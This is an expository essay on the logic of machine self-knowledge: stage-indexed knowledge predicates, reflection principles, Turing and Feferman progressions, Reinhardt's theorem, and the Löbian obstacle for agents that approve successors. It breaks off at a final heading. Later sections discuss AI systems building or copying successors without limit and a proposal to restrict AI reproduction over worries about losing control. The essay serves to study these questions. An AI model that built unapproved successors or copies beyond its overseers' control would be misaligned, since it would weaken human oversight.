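Let q be "there are infinitely many primes", which PA proves, and let c be "PA is consistent". The agent's log has four lines.

| Line | Stage | Entry | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | I know that there are infinitely many primes | K₀(⌜q⌝) |
| 2 | 1 | I know that PA is consistent | K₁(⌜c⌝) |
| 3 | 1 | I know that at stage 0 I did not know that PA is consistent | K₁(⌜¬K₀(⌜c⌝)⌝) |
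| 4 | 2 | I know that at stage 0 I knew that there are infinitely many primes | K₂(⌜K₀(⌜q⌝)⌝) |

Suppose the agent is at stage 2 and has kept no proofs. It can infer q from line 1, because it has known the factivity of K₀ since stage 1. It can also infer c from line 2, and ¬K₀(⌜c⌝) from line 3, because at stage 2 it knows the factivity of K₁.

Line 4 is harder to use, although it only quotes line 1, because its outer predicate is K₂ and the agent does not know the factivity of K₂ until stage 3. While line 1 is still in the log, the agent can use it instead. If someone has deleted line 1, the agent must either prove q again or wait until stage 3, when it can infer K₀(⌜q⌝) from line 4 by the factivity of K₂, and then q by the factivity of K₀. Every layer of quotation requires another instance of factivity, and the outermost index determines how long the agent has to wait.

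The agent can't rely on a line it has just written, but when it wrote line 4, it had a proof of K₀(⌜q⌝) and could use that proof directly. The restriction matters only once the agent no longer has the proof.

### Reports of ignorance

Suppose someone asks the agent at stage 0 whether PA is consistent, and it writes "I do not know". The line is true, but the agent can't prove it at stage 0. Written with its index, as ¬K₀(⌜c⌝), the line stays true after every upgrade, because upgrades don't change what PA proves. The agent proves it at stage 1 and records the result in line 3.

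Without its index, the line is ¬K(⌜c⌝). An agent at stage 1 that takes K to mean what it knows now will find this line false since, according to line 2, it knows c. If it accepts both lines as premises, it has K(⌜c⌝) and ¬K(⌜c⌝) and can prove anything, even though both lines were correct when it wrote them.

Positive reports stay true despite this mistake if the agent keeps what it knew. K₀(⌜p⌝) then implies K₁(⌜p⌝), so "I know p" is still true at stage 1 without an index. A designer who tests the log only on positive entries may therefore not notice that the indices are missing. Ignorance carries back to earlier stages, so if the agent doesn't know p at stage 2, it didn't know p at stage 0 either.

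An index can also be too coarse. The program might search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture for an hour, stop, and write "at stage 0 I do not know Goldbach's conjecture". If K₀ means "PA proves", this line may be false even with its index, because PA may have a proof that takes two hours to find. "I found no proof in the first hour" is a safer entry, and the program can check it within arithmetic by repeating the search.

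### Trusting each line and trusting the whole log

The procedure uses a separate instance of factivity for each line. Alexander calls this expressing the truth of a theory in a "local" sense, with infinitely many axioms in place of a single one. The agent at stage 1 knows "if I knew p at stage 0, then p" for every sentence p of arithmetic. It can't combine these into the sentence "everything I knew at stage 0 is true", which would have the form

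for every x, if K₀(x) then True(x).

By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic can't define a predicate True that covers all its own sentences. The designers can add one as a new symbol, True₀, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". But the sentence stating that the agent's stage 0 reports are true contains True₀, so True₀ doesn't cover it. To call that sentence true, the agent needs another truth predicate, True₁.

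The agent doesn't need a truth predicate to assess a log that is already finished. If it reported knowing p₁ to p₁₀₀, it can assert the conjunction of those sentences. It can also admit to a mistake it can't locate by asserting the negation of that conjunction. It does need a truth predicate to vouch for everything it could have reported at stage 0, because PA has infinitely many theorems.

Between the schema and the single sentence there is a stronger schema called uniform reflection. For each formula φ(x), it has one axiom that covers all numbers at once:

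for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Let φ(x) be "there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2". Suppose the agent at stage 1 proves that, for every number x, stage 0 could prove φ(x). The ordinary reflection principle, which logicians call local, gives the agent a separate conditional for each number n, "if stage 0 could prove φ(n), then φ(n)", but a proof can use only finitely many of these. With uniform reflection, the agent can conclude that there are infinitely many such pairs. Uniform reflection still requires a new axiom for each formula, so it does not yet express trust in the whole log.

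### Continuing past the finite stages

An agent that keeps adding reflection principles will prove more and more. Turing studied how far this can go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He started from a system L, formed a more complete system from it, and repeated the process to get L₁, L₂ and so on. He then combined all of these into a system L_ω and continued from there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ordinal logics* (1998) describes his aim as overcoming the incompleteness that Gödel had found.

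The indices in such a series are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, which comes after all the ordinals of the form ω + n. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) puts one of Turing's series into modern terms. Each stage α + 1 adds the local reflection principle for the theory at stage α. At a limit such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, the theory combines all the earlier ones.

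The finite stages are the series T₀, T₁, T₂, … from the consistency proof for the levels. At stage ω, the agent knows of each finite stage separately that it is factive. It learns that stage ω itself is factive at ω + 1, where it can first prove things that depend on all the finite stages being reliable together.

An agent can state a reflection principle only if it can describe the axioms of the earlier theory in arithmetic. For an infinite stage, it needs a program that puts the earlier stages in order. Different programs can produce the same ordinal, and Pakhomov and colleagues stress that what the theories prove depends on the program as well as the ordinal.

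A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, states that every number has some property that a program can check. Turing proved in his completeness theorem that for every true Π₁ sentence, there is a way of presenting ω + 1 such that the theory at that stage proves the sentence. This does not by itself show that an agent could settle Goldbach's conjecture by trusting its earlier selves often enough.

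The proof works differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, it hides the truth of the sentence in the notation for the ordinal, and the infinitely many consistency axioms before stage ω play no role. An unusual definition of the axioms at stage 0 would serve just as well. For Goldbach's conjecture, the definition could be:

x is an axiom of S if x is an axiom of PA, or if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes and x is the sentence 0 = 1.

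A program can list these axioms by listing the axioms of PA while testing even numbers, and adding 0 = 1 if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, S has exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that if the conjecture is false, S is inconsistent. An agent that adds the axiom "S is consistent" can therefore prove Goldbach's conjecture in a line or two.

The designers aren't justified in adding that axiom unless they already know that the conjecture is true. They may be sure that PA is consistent, but they can't tell that S is the same theory as PA without knowing that there is no counterexample. For the same reason, when the agent confirms that a log entry comes from stage 0, it must describe stage 0 by the axioms its program actually used, in the form in which the program used them. A different description of the same theory could bring in assumptions that nobody has checked.

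### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that iterated local reflection would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this in 1962 by showing that it proves only what follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, and some truths of arithmetic do not follow from these. But he also showed that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection, meaning that for every true sentence of arithmetic, some presentation of an ordinal leads to a theory that proves it.

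Feferman's construction may need ordinals as large as ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found much smaller ones by allowing any program that orders the stages, whereas Feferman had used Stephen Kleene's system of notations. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If it is true, it can be proved along some presentation of ω + 1. They also show that some true sentence of the same form, "for every x there is a y", can't be proved along any presentation of ω or a smaller ordinal. Sentences with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" need longer series, of length ω² + 1, ω³ + 1 and so on.

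One of their new proofs makes it easy to see where the truth of the sentence enters:

1. They turn a sentence φ into a program that puts certain numbers in order. PA can prove that the result is a linear order. If φ is true, the order is also a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. If φ is false, it has one.
2. They iterate uniform reflection along this order and then take one more step. The resulting theory proves that induction along the order is valid.
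3. From this form of induction, the theory proves φ.

Steps 2 and 3 work for any order that PA can recognise as linear, whether or not it is a well-ordering, so the theory proves φ even if φ is false. In that case, the agent could trace its trust back from one stage to an earlier one forever. The designers can rule this out only by showing that the order is a well-ordering, which amounts to showing that φ is true.

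They also can't avoid the problem by choosing one good series in advance. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman found paths through Kleene's notations along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and Feferman emphasised that this limits what the results tell us about knowledge. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that along other paths, an agent can iterate uniform reflection through all the constructive ordinals and still fail to prove a true Π₁ sentence, as a contributor to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list points out in the thread *Progressions of theories*.

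A reply in that discussion gives a sensible condition for counting a theory in such a series as part of our knowledge: we must know that its index is a notation for an ordinal. Designers can meet this condition for familiar notations, such as the usual ones for ω·2 or ω². Pakhomov and colleagues note that with natural notations like these, the number of iterations needed to reach a theory does reflect its strength. An agent that stops at stage 2 needs no notation for an infinite ordinal, but it still needs an honest description of its axioms at stages 0 and 1.

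### A knower who learns that she was right

Horsten's idealised knower also gains knowledge in stages indexed by the ordinals, but at each ordinary stage she learns only that her earlier knowledge was true. At limit stages, Horsten first lets her use the ω-rule. If she has proved A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on at earlier stages, she concludes that A holds of every number. With this rule, she eventually knows every truth of arithmetic. Horsten mentions that Gödel and Hilbert were sympathetic to this outcome but that many philosophers and mathematicians object to it. The rule does not help the designer of a log, because no program can finish checking infinitely many entries before drawing a conclusion.

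The more cautious option is to let her keep what she knew before each limit and infer nothing further at the limit. Horsten finds the resulting growth "uninteresting". In his later constructions, her knowledge stays constant while the set of sentences she definitely can't know grows.

Without the ω-rule, she learns no new arithmetic. Any proof she gives uses only finitely many facts of the form "C is true" or "C is not true". We can replace "true" throughout the proof with "is on this list", where the list contains each sentence C for which the proof uses "C is true". As long as her earlier knowledge was consistent, the proof still works, and PA can carry it out unaided.

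Horsten's cautious knower adds "p is true" only for sentences she already knows. An agent that did this with its old log would learn nothing new about numbers. Reflection is much stronger because it gives the agent at stage 1 factivity even for sentences it has no proof of, such as 0 = 1, and that instance lets it prove that PA is consistent.

### Adding stages to a language with one K

Timothy Carlson used stages for a different purpose. In 2000 he studied a machine with a single knowledge operator K that knows each instance of K(φ) → φ, meaning that if the machine knows φ, then φ is true. To prove these instances true, one has to show that all the machine's axioms are true, but the instances are themselves axioms. Carlson avoided this circularity by dividing the machine's knowledge into stages, a method called stratification.

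Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, gives a simpler version for a weaker theory. He writes K^α for what the agent knows after time α, where α is an ordinal. K^α(φ) is true if φ follows from the agent's axioms that mention only times before α. The truth of K^α(φ) → φ then depends only on axioms with smaller indices, so one can prove these sentences true stage by stage.

To translate a formula with plain K's, Alexander chooses an infinite set of ordinals, such as ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and works outwards from the innermost K. Each K gets the smallest ordinal in the set that does not already occur inside it. His example is

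K(1 = 0) → KK(1 = 0).

On the left there is only one K, which gets ω. On the right, the inner K also gets ω, and the outer K gets ω·2 because ω is already taken. The result is

K^ω(1 = 0) → K^(ω·2)K^ω(1 = 0).

If the agent knows at time ω that 1 = 0, then at time ω·2 it knows that it knew this at time ω. It needs a later time for this because at time ω it has only axioms about times before ω. Those axioms may well imply 1 = 0, but in general they don't imply anything about what the agent knows at ω.

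With the ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on as indices, the same method turns knowledge of factivity, K(K(p) → p), into K^1(K^0(p) → p). This is Anderson's axiom for levels 0 and 1, except that K is now an operator rather than a predicate. The log entry that quotes stage 0 also follows the pattern, since its outer index, 2, is higher than its inner index, 0.

Closure doesn't always survive the translation. Alexander considers this instance: if the agent knows K(1 = 0) → 1 = 0, and it knows K(1 = 0), then it knows 1 = 0. With the indices 0 and 1 it becomes

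K^1(K^0(1 = 0) → 1 = 0) → (K^1K^0(1 = 0) → K^0(1 = 0)).

The agent has both premises at stage 1, but the translation puts the conclusion at stage 0, because the last K has no other K inside it. Suppose an agent starts with the absurd axiom "I know that 1 = 0" and the axiom that whatever it knows is true. It derives 1 = 0 at stage 1. Both axioms mention K^0, so the agent can't use them at stage 0. It therefore doesn't know 1 = 0 at that stage, and the translated sentence is false. An agent that made this mistake in its log would date a conclusion earlier than its premises allow.

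Alexander's solution requires the agent to know closure, K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)), only when K's are nested no deeper in φ than in ψ. Closure still holds of the agent without this restriction, but the agent need not know that it does. Alexander also drops the principle that the agent knows what it knows. Carlson's theory keeps both this principle and the agent's knowledge of unrestricted closure, but needs a much harder proof.

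### When later stages add nothing

Both theories have a property called collapse. In Alexander's version, suppose φ mentions only times before ω. If the agent knows φ at time ω·2, or at any later time, then it already knew φ at time ω. The same holds at each later multiple of ω.

The proof depends on the theory being uniform, which means that if it has an axiom, it also has every version of that axiom with other indices in the same order. For example, if K^1K^0(1 = 0) is an axiom, then so is K^βK^α(1 = 0) whenever α is less than β. Suppose that at time ω·2 the agent proves a sentence about K^3, using axioms that mention the times 3, 7, ω and ω + 5. Replacing ω with 8 and ω + 5 with 9 throughout keeps the indices in the same order, so by uniformity the new axioms also belong to the theory. The conclusion doesn't change, because it mentions only time 3. The new proof uses only finite times,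 so the agent could have given it by time ω.

This works because a proof uses only finitely many indices, and there are always more indices below ω. It fails at finite stages. For example, if a proof at stage 2 uses both 0 and 1, they can't be moved to two different indices below 1, because 0 is the only one.

Carlson's theory collapses at multiples of ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's principle, which is far larger than ω. *Self-referential theories* shows why a stronger theory needs larger ordinals. Some of its axioms state that two particular stages know the same sentences, so renumbering a proof has to preserve a second relation between the indices as well as their order. Carlson's earlier work on ordinals guarantees that suitable replacements always exist below a multiple of ε₀. In Alexander's weaker theory, renumbering has to preserve only the order, so ω is enough.

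A designer can also use collapse to determine when it is safe to drop an index. If the agent does not know an arithmetical sentence p at time ω, it won't know p at any later time, so "I do not know p" stays true without a date. Alexander proves more generally that a sentence with plain K's is true of the agent exactly if its translation using multiples of ω is true of the agent's stages. At smaller indices, the mistake with "I do not know" is still possible. An agent can truly report ¬K^0(p) and K^1(p), but these reports contradict each other if the indices are erased.

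In Turing's series, by contrast, each stage α + 1 proves a sentence of pure arithmetic that stage α could not prove, namely that the theory at stage α is consistent. The agents in the series can prove this because they have an arithmetical description of their earlier axioms. Adding such a description to Alexander's theory would make it no longer uniform. If an axiom stated that a certain program lists what the agent knows at time 0, uniformity would require the same axiom about time 5, which would be false if the agent had learned anything in between.

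The agent with the log is in Turing's position. It knows which axioms it had at stage 0, but its designers may give it new ones at any upgrade, so it has to keep the stage index on every report of ignorance.

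## Checking what the agent can know about its own program and truthfulness

The agent with the log knows which axioms it had at stage 0, and at stage 1 it learns that what it proved from them is true. William Reinhardt proved in the mid-1980s that a truthful agent can't know both which axioms it has now and that what it proves from them is true, although knowing both would be useful.

For this result, the agent is a program that lists the sentences it knows, one after another. Logicians number all programs and write W_e for the set of numbers that program e lists. If program e lists the codes of exactly those sentences that the agent knows, then for every sentence p

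K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e.

The agent knows its own program if it knows all these equivalences for this e. K is an operator here, as in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*.

### Why the agent can't know both

A knowledge operator normally avoids the knower paradox because we can't use the diagonal lemma to build a knower sentence from it. An agent that knows its own program loses this protection, because it can replace K(p) with a statement about numbers. The short proof in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* relies on this replacement. It starts by assuming that the agent is truthful, knows the axioms of PA, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows both its own program, e, and every instance of K(p) → p.

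1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∉ W_e.
2. Since the agent is program e, K(G) ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∈ W_e. Together with step 1, this gives K(G) ↔ ¬G.
3. If G were false, the agent would know G, and by factivity G would be true. So G is true.
4. The argument so far used axioms of PA, one instance of factivity and one equivalence about the agent's program. The agent knows all of these, so it also knows G.
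5. By step 2, K(G) implies ¬G, which contradicts step 3.

An agent that does not know factivity never reaches step 4, so only its designer can prove the sentence, as with ¬D in the knower paradox.

Suppose a designer still lets the agent read its own source code and adds factivity to its axioms. The agent then derives G and lists it. Whenever a program lists a sentence, PA can prove that it does, so the agent also proves ⌜G⌝ ∈ W_e, which is equivalent to ¬G. The agent now knows both G and ¬G, so it will go on to list every sentence.

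Reinhardt's contradiction arises even if the agent doesn't know its whole program, as Alexander (2018) explains in *A machine that knows its own code*. The agent only needs to know, for one suitable formula φ(x), a program that lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x). An agent that knew its whole program could work out such a program for any formula. For example, if φ(x) is "program x runs forever", it could search the list of sentences it knows for those of this form and extract the numbers.

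### Knowing that it is truthful

An agent can know its own program or know that it is truthful, but not both. To construct an agent that knows it is truthful, let Σ be a theory with the axioms of PA, factivity, and axioms stating that the agent knows tautologies and arithmetic and can apply modus ponens. Because factivity is itself an axiom of Σ, reading K(p) as "Σ proves p" leads to the circularity that Carlson avoided with stages.

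*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* simplifies an argument by Stewart Shapiro and Carlson that needs no stages. It starts with a different reading:

K(p) holds if p is true and Σ proves p.

This definition is not circular, because whether K(p) holds depends only on Σ and on the truth of the shorter sentence p. The definition makes factivity trivially true, and the other axioms are easy to check. Since every axiom of Σ is true, everything Σ proves is also true. The condition that p is true is therefore redundant, and K(p) holds exactly when Σ proves p. A program can list what Σ proves, so the agent is a program. It knows factivity because factivity is an axiom of Σ.

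Reinhardt conjectured that such an agent could also know that it is some program. The difference from the forbidden knowledge lies in the order of two symbols:

- ∃e K(∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e)) states that there is a particular program that the agent knows to be the right one;
- K(∃e ∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e)) states that the agent knows there is a right one.

Similarly, someone can know that an anonymous letter has an author without knowing who it is. Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, using stratification. The shorter argument doesn't obviously extend to this case, because the new axiom is true only if a program can list what the agent knows. The temporary reading of K mentions truth, and no program can list the truths of arithmetic.

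Carlson's theorem bears on the argument, made by J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989, that Gödel's theorems show the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers only the mathematical output of an idealised mind. He uses a formal system, EAT, with axioms for truth, for provability in a given formal system, and for what such a mind could prove. EAT proves Gödel's own, weaker conclusion that either this mind is not a machine or some mathematical truths are beyond it. But Koellner reports that, by the results of Reinhardt and Carlson, EAT can't prove that the mind is not a machine. The axioms leave open that we are truthful machines and know this, but don't know which machines we are.

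### Knowing which program it is

The agent in *A machine that knows its own code* knows exactly which program it is. It is truthful but does not know that it is. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a shorter version of the construction.

For any number e, let Σ_e be a theory with these axioms:

- the axioms of PA;
- the agent knows tautologies and arithmetic, and can apply modus ponens;
- K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e, for every sentence p;
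- K(a), for every axiom a of the kinds above.

Factivity is not among them. Some program lists everything that follows from Σ_e, and we can compute its number, f(e), from e. For most choices of e, programs e and f(e) are unrelated. If program e lists the prime numbers, then Σ_e describes an agent that knows exactly the sentences with prime codes. No agent that draws consequences knows exactly those sentences. The construction needs an e for which program e lists everything that follows from Σ_e.

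Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem supplies one. It states that for every computable function f there is a number e such that W_e = W_f(e). The proof feeds a program to itself, much as the diagonal lemma does with a formula:

1. For any number x, write the program "run program x on the input x; if it returns a number y, list whatever program y lists". Let d(x) be the number of this program. We can compute d(x) without running program x.
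2. Some program computes f(d(x)) from x. Let v be its number.
3. Let e be d(v). Program e runs program v on the input v, obtains f(d(v)), which is f(e), and lists whatever program f(e) lists.

For this e, suppose the agent knows exactly what follows from Σ_e. Program e then lists what the agent knows, so all the equivalences in the third group of axioms are true. The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from Σ_e is true, and the agent is truthful. This time the argument isn't circular, because no axiom of Σ_e states that the agent is truthful. By Reinhardt's result, the agent can't know the instance of factivity for its own sentence G.

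The agent at stage 0 is in the same position when K means "PA proves".

### What agents can know about one another

Kₙ refers to a single agent at different stages. For several agents, Knowsᵢ(p) means "agent i knows p". *Self-referential theories* arranges infinitely many agents in a well-founded partial order and constructs two kinds of truthful families.

| | Families in which agents know their own programs | Families in which agents know they are truthful |
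|---|---|---|
| Whose programs an agent knows | every agent's, including its own | only those of agents below it |
| Whose truthfulness an agent knows | only that of agents below it | its own and that of agents below it |
| Whom it knows to be some program | every agent | every agent |

If the agents know their own programs, the proof is short. Applying the recursion theorem once gives a program that lists what each agent knows, labelled by agent. We can then prove by induction on the order that the agents are truthful, as in the soundness proof for the levels.

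If an agent also has axioms about its own truthfulness, this argument becomes circular, so Alexander uses stratification again. He also weakens what agents know about the closure of agents above them. If a higher agent knows p → q and p, a lower agent can conclude that the higher agent knows "q and p", but the weakened axiom doesn't include q by itself. Keeping p in the conclusion prevents it from getting an earlier date than the premises, which was the problem with closure in his theory of a single agent.

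In both kinds of family, an agent knows the program and the truthfulness of every agent below it. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, calls this relation total endorsement. Agent i totally endorses agent j if

- agent i knows every instance of factivity for agent j, including those that generalise over numbers, such as "for every x, if agent j knows φ(x), then φ(x)";
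- for every formula φ(x), agent i knows a program that lists exactly the numbers x for which agent j knows φ(x).

Reinhardt's result is then that no agent totally endorses itself.

### Measuring agents by the ordinals they can name

Some programs can serve as names for ordinals. Alexander calls a program an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation, and takes the smallest set of programs that fits this description. The ordinal it names is the smallest one greater than all the ordinals that its outputs name. For example:

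- A program that stops without printing anything names 0.
- A program that prints only that program names 1.
- A program that prints a name for 0, then one for 1, then one for 2, and so on forever, names ω.
- A program that prints only the name for ω names ω + 1.

No program can print all the ordinal notations. Such a program would be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and the ordinal it names would be greater than itself.

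The agents' language gains a predicate O, where O(n) means that program n is an ordinal notation. The agents need to know only one axiom about O, that if everything program n prints is an ordinal notation, then so is program n. An agent knows a notation n if it knows O(n), and its ordinal measure is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. An agent that knew notations for all the finite numbers, but for nothing larger, would have the measure ω.

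Alexander proves that if agent i totally endorses agent j, then agent i has the higher measure:

1. Agent i knows a program, n, that lists exactly the numbers x for which agent j knows O(x).
2. Agent i also knows that agent j is truthful, so it knows that everything program n lists is an ordinal notation.
3. By the axiom for O, agent i knows O(n).
4. Program n names the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which agent j knows a notation. That ordinal is agent j's measure.
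5. Since agent i knows a notation for this ordinal, its own measure is higher.

The proof doesn't use the diagonal lemma, and the agents' language doesn't need to include addition. The argument also gives a new proof of Reinhardt's result for agents that know the axiom for O, because an agent that totally endorsed itself would have a higher measure than itself.

Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. So there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, and truthful families like those in the table can't exist for an order with an infinite descending chain.

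*Self-referential theories* proves that, without the predicate O, truthful families of both kinds exist for some orders with an infinite descending chain, though the proof doesn't produce an example. If truthful families existed only for well-founded orders, one could define "well-founded" as "has a truthful family", using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, but well-foundedness is too complex to define that way. Each agent in such a chain still endorses the next, but it lacks the vocabulary to combine what it knows about the next agent into a name for a larger ordinal.

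### Growing agents and lines of designers

The theorem does not rule out an agent that grows stage by stage. Suppose the agent knows the axiom for O at every stage, and each upgrade adds uniform reflection for the previous stage. Each stage then totally endorses all the earlier ones and has a higher measure than they do. The series can continue through stages ω, ω + 1 and beyond, because there is no largest ordinal.

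If each designer in a line totally endorses its successor, the measure falls at each step, so the line must end. But the theorem sets no fixed limit on the line's length. A designer with the measure ω·2 can endorse a successor with the measure ω + 1,000,000 or ω + 1,000,000,000, and the measures can then fall by one at each step.

Alexander uses the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He uses the ordinal measure to measure intelligence, because naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise. He argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's program. If the designer wants its successor to be intelligent, it will also design the successor to believe no mathematical falsehoods. The designer therefore totally endorses its successor, so by the theorem the successor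 must be less intelligent. He concludes that this "seems to disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an explosion. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares the result to a principle named after Thomas Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

The argument's weakest step assumes that if a successor is truthful, its designer knows this. The stage 1 agent totally endorses the stage 0 agent, so the theorem implies that it is more intelligent by Alexander's measure. Yet the stage 0 agent could have written the stage 1 agent's program, since adding uniform reflection to a list of axioms is mechanical. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the stage 0 agent does not know that its successor is truthful. The stage 1 agent can write the stage 2 agent's program in the same way,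 and so on without end. If the first theory is sound, every agent in this series is truthful.

The theorem therefore rules out an endless line of designers only if each one knows that its successor is truthful. Alexander confirms this in his answer to an objection about copying. He notes that an agent that knows its own program can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy is truthful. Such copies can go on making copies forever, with no loss of intelligence. The theorem limits a designer that builds only what it can prove truthful, but not one that relies on tests or is willing to take the risk.

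Alexander's premise that designers know their successors' programs is more plausible, at least at the moment of creation. He supports it with Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures. Koellner's longer quotation shows that Gödel was discussing whether mathematics is our own creation, not programming. The remark would be false of programmers, who often can't tell whether a program they wrote will ever stop. But the theorem requires only that the designer know the program, not everything about how it behaves.

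After its creation, the successor may learn from its surroundings. Alexander replies that it will have made only finitely many observations at any time, and that someone could inform the designer of all of them. This changes the comparison, because the designer may learn from them too. Suppose a reliable mathematician teaches the successor a notation for an ordinal beyond the designer's measure. If the designer then accepts the same lesson, its new measure may exceed the successor's, but the successor may still be more intelligent than the designer was when it built the successor.

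The measure also leaves out most of what people fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion. Alexander acknowledges that a successor could be much faster than its designer and better at solving practical problems. He adds that the theorem still covers a successor too fast to simulate, because the designer can endorse the successor's program by reasoning about its code without running it. But an explosion of speed or engineering skill would be dramatic even if every new machine could name fewer ordinals than the last, and it might need only ten generations rather than infinitely many.

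Alexander makes an exception for designers that work together. Two machines could each write part of a third machine's program and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole program, so neither would totally endorse the new machine, even if they trusted each other enough to know that it was truthful. He says the new machine might then be more intelligent than both, but he does not construct an example.

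An agent that doesn't know another agent's program can know that the other is truthful without having a higher measure. Suppose an agent knows the axiom for O, some arithmetic and every instance of factivity for a much stronger truthful agent, but has no information about what that stronger agent knows. The factivity axioms would all be true even if the stronger agent knew nothing, so they don't help the weaker agent recognise any new notations, and its measure stays below the stronger agent's.

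A single designer can't get the same benefit by choosing its successor's program at random from a finite list. Alexander points out that to know the result will be truthful, the designer must know that every program on the list is truthful, so it totally endorses them all. The exception is also limited if one machine built both collaborators without help. If that original machine can work out the new machine's program and truthfulness from those of the collaborators, the new machine has a lower measure than the original. Alexander suggests that people who worry about losing control of AI might therefore create only one such machine, to constrain how far it could reproduce. This would work only if the machine refused to build any successor it could not prove truthful.

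## Trusting a later or equally strong self

A machine that will only build successors it can prove truthful has a harder task than an agent that reads its old log. The agent at stage 1 can use lines from stage 0 because its theory, T₁, contains the reflection principle for T₀. For the agent at stage 0 to trust its stage 1 successor in the same way, T₀ would have to contain the reflection principle for T₁. PA proves that T₁ proves everything T₀ proves, so the agent would also have the reflection principle for T₀. Trusting a stronger successor therefore includes trusting an equally strong one, which Löb's theorem rules out.

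### The approval rule

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that take an action only if they have proved that it will achieve their goal or change nothing that matters. Building a successor is also an action, so it needs the same kind of proof. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

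Suppose the agent's log is filling the disk, and its goal is to lose no lines. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that will look for new ways to compress the log. Both reason in the same theory T. The successor will run a compression program c only after proving in T that c is lossless, meaning that the original log can always be recovered. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove, for every program c:

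if the successor runs c, then T proves that c is lossless.

To approve the successor, it has to prove:

if the successor runs c, then c is lossless.

The step from the first sentence to the second is the reflection principle for T, applied to sentences of the form "c is lossless". The agent reasons in T, so it needs this principle as a theorem of T.

The agent needs the principle even for absurd programs. Suppose the program c deletes every second line. T proves that c is not lossless, so the agent has to show that the successor will never run c. The agent knows only that the successor would first need a proof in T that c is lossless. It must therefore prove in T that no such proof exists, but then T would prove its own consistency.

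The agent has no such trouble with its own actions, because once it has proved that a program is lossless, it can run it. It can also approve a successor if it can simulate everything the successor will do, but a successor that the agent can simulate in full is hardly worth building. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

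### Why T can't contain its own reflection principle

Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. In the proof, □p is short for "T proves p". The proof uses three facts about any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list:

- if T proves p, then T proves □p;
- T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
- T proves □p → □□p.

Assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Each line of the table is then a theorem of T.

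| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | line 1 and the first fact |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □A) | line 2 and the second fact, used twice |
| 4 | □L → □□L | the third fact |
| 5 | □L → □A | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → A | line 5 and the assumption □A → A |
| 7 | L | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □L | line 7 and the first fact |
| 9 | A | lines 6 and 8 |

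If T contained its whole reflection principle, A could be any sentence, including 0 = 1, so T would be inconsistent. When A is 0 = 1, L is equivalent to "T does not prove L", which is Gödel's sentence. The proof is then the knower paradox with provability in place of knowledge.

An agent under the approval rule can therefore never approve a successor merely because the successor reasons in T. LessWrong's page calls this the Löbian obstacle.

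### Giving each successor a weaker theory

The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. If it reasons in T₅, it has the reflection principle for T₄ and can approve a successor that reasons in T₄. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on. The fifth and last successor reasons in T₀, which is PA, and can't approve another agent that reasons in PA.

Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the line of successors but doesn't prevent it. An agent with T_ω has the reflection principle for every finite stage, so it can give its successor T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. But it must choose some finite stage, and from there the line ends after finitely many steps, as before. The same descent limits a line of designers in which each one totally endorses the next.

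The successors can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new branches after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all hydras. If each stage adds uniform reflection, T₁ proves the general statement, because PA can verify that it has a proof for each height, but the successor with T₀ can no longer prove it.

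### A line that does not descend

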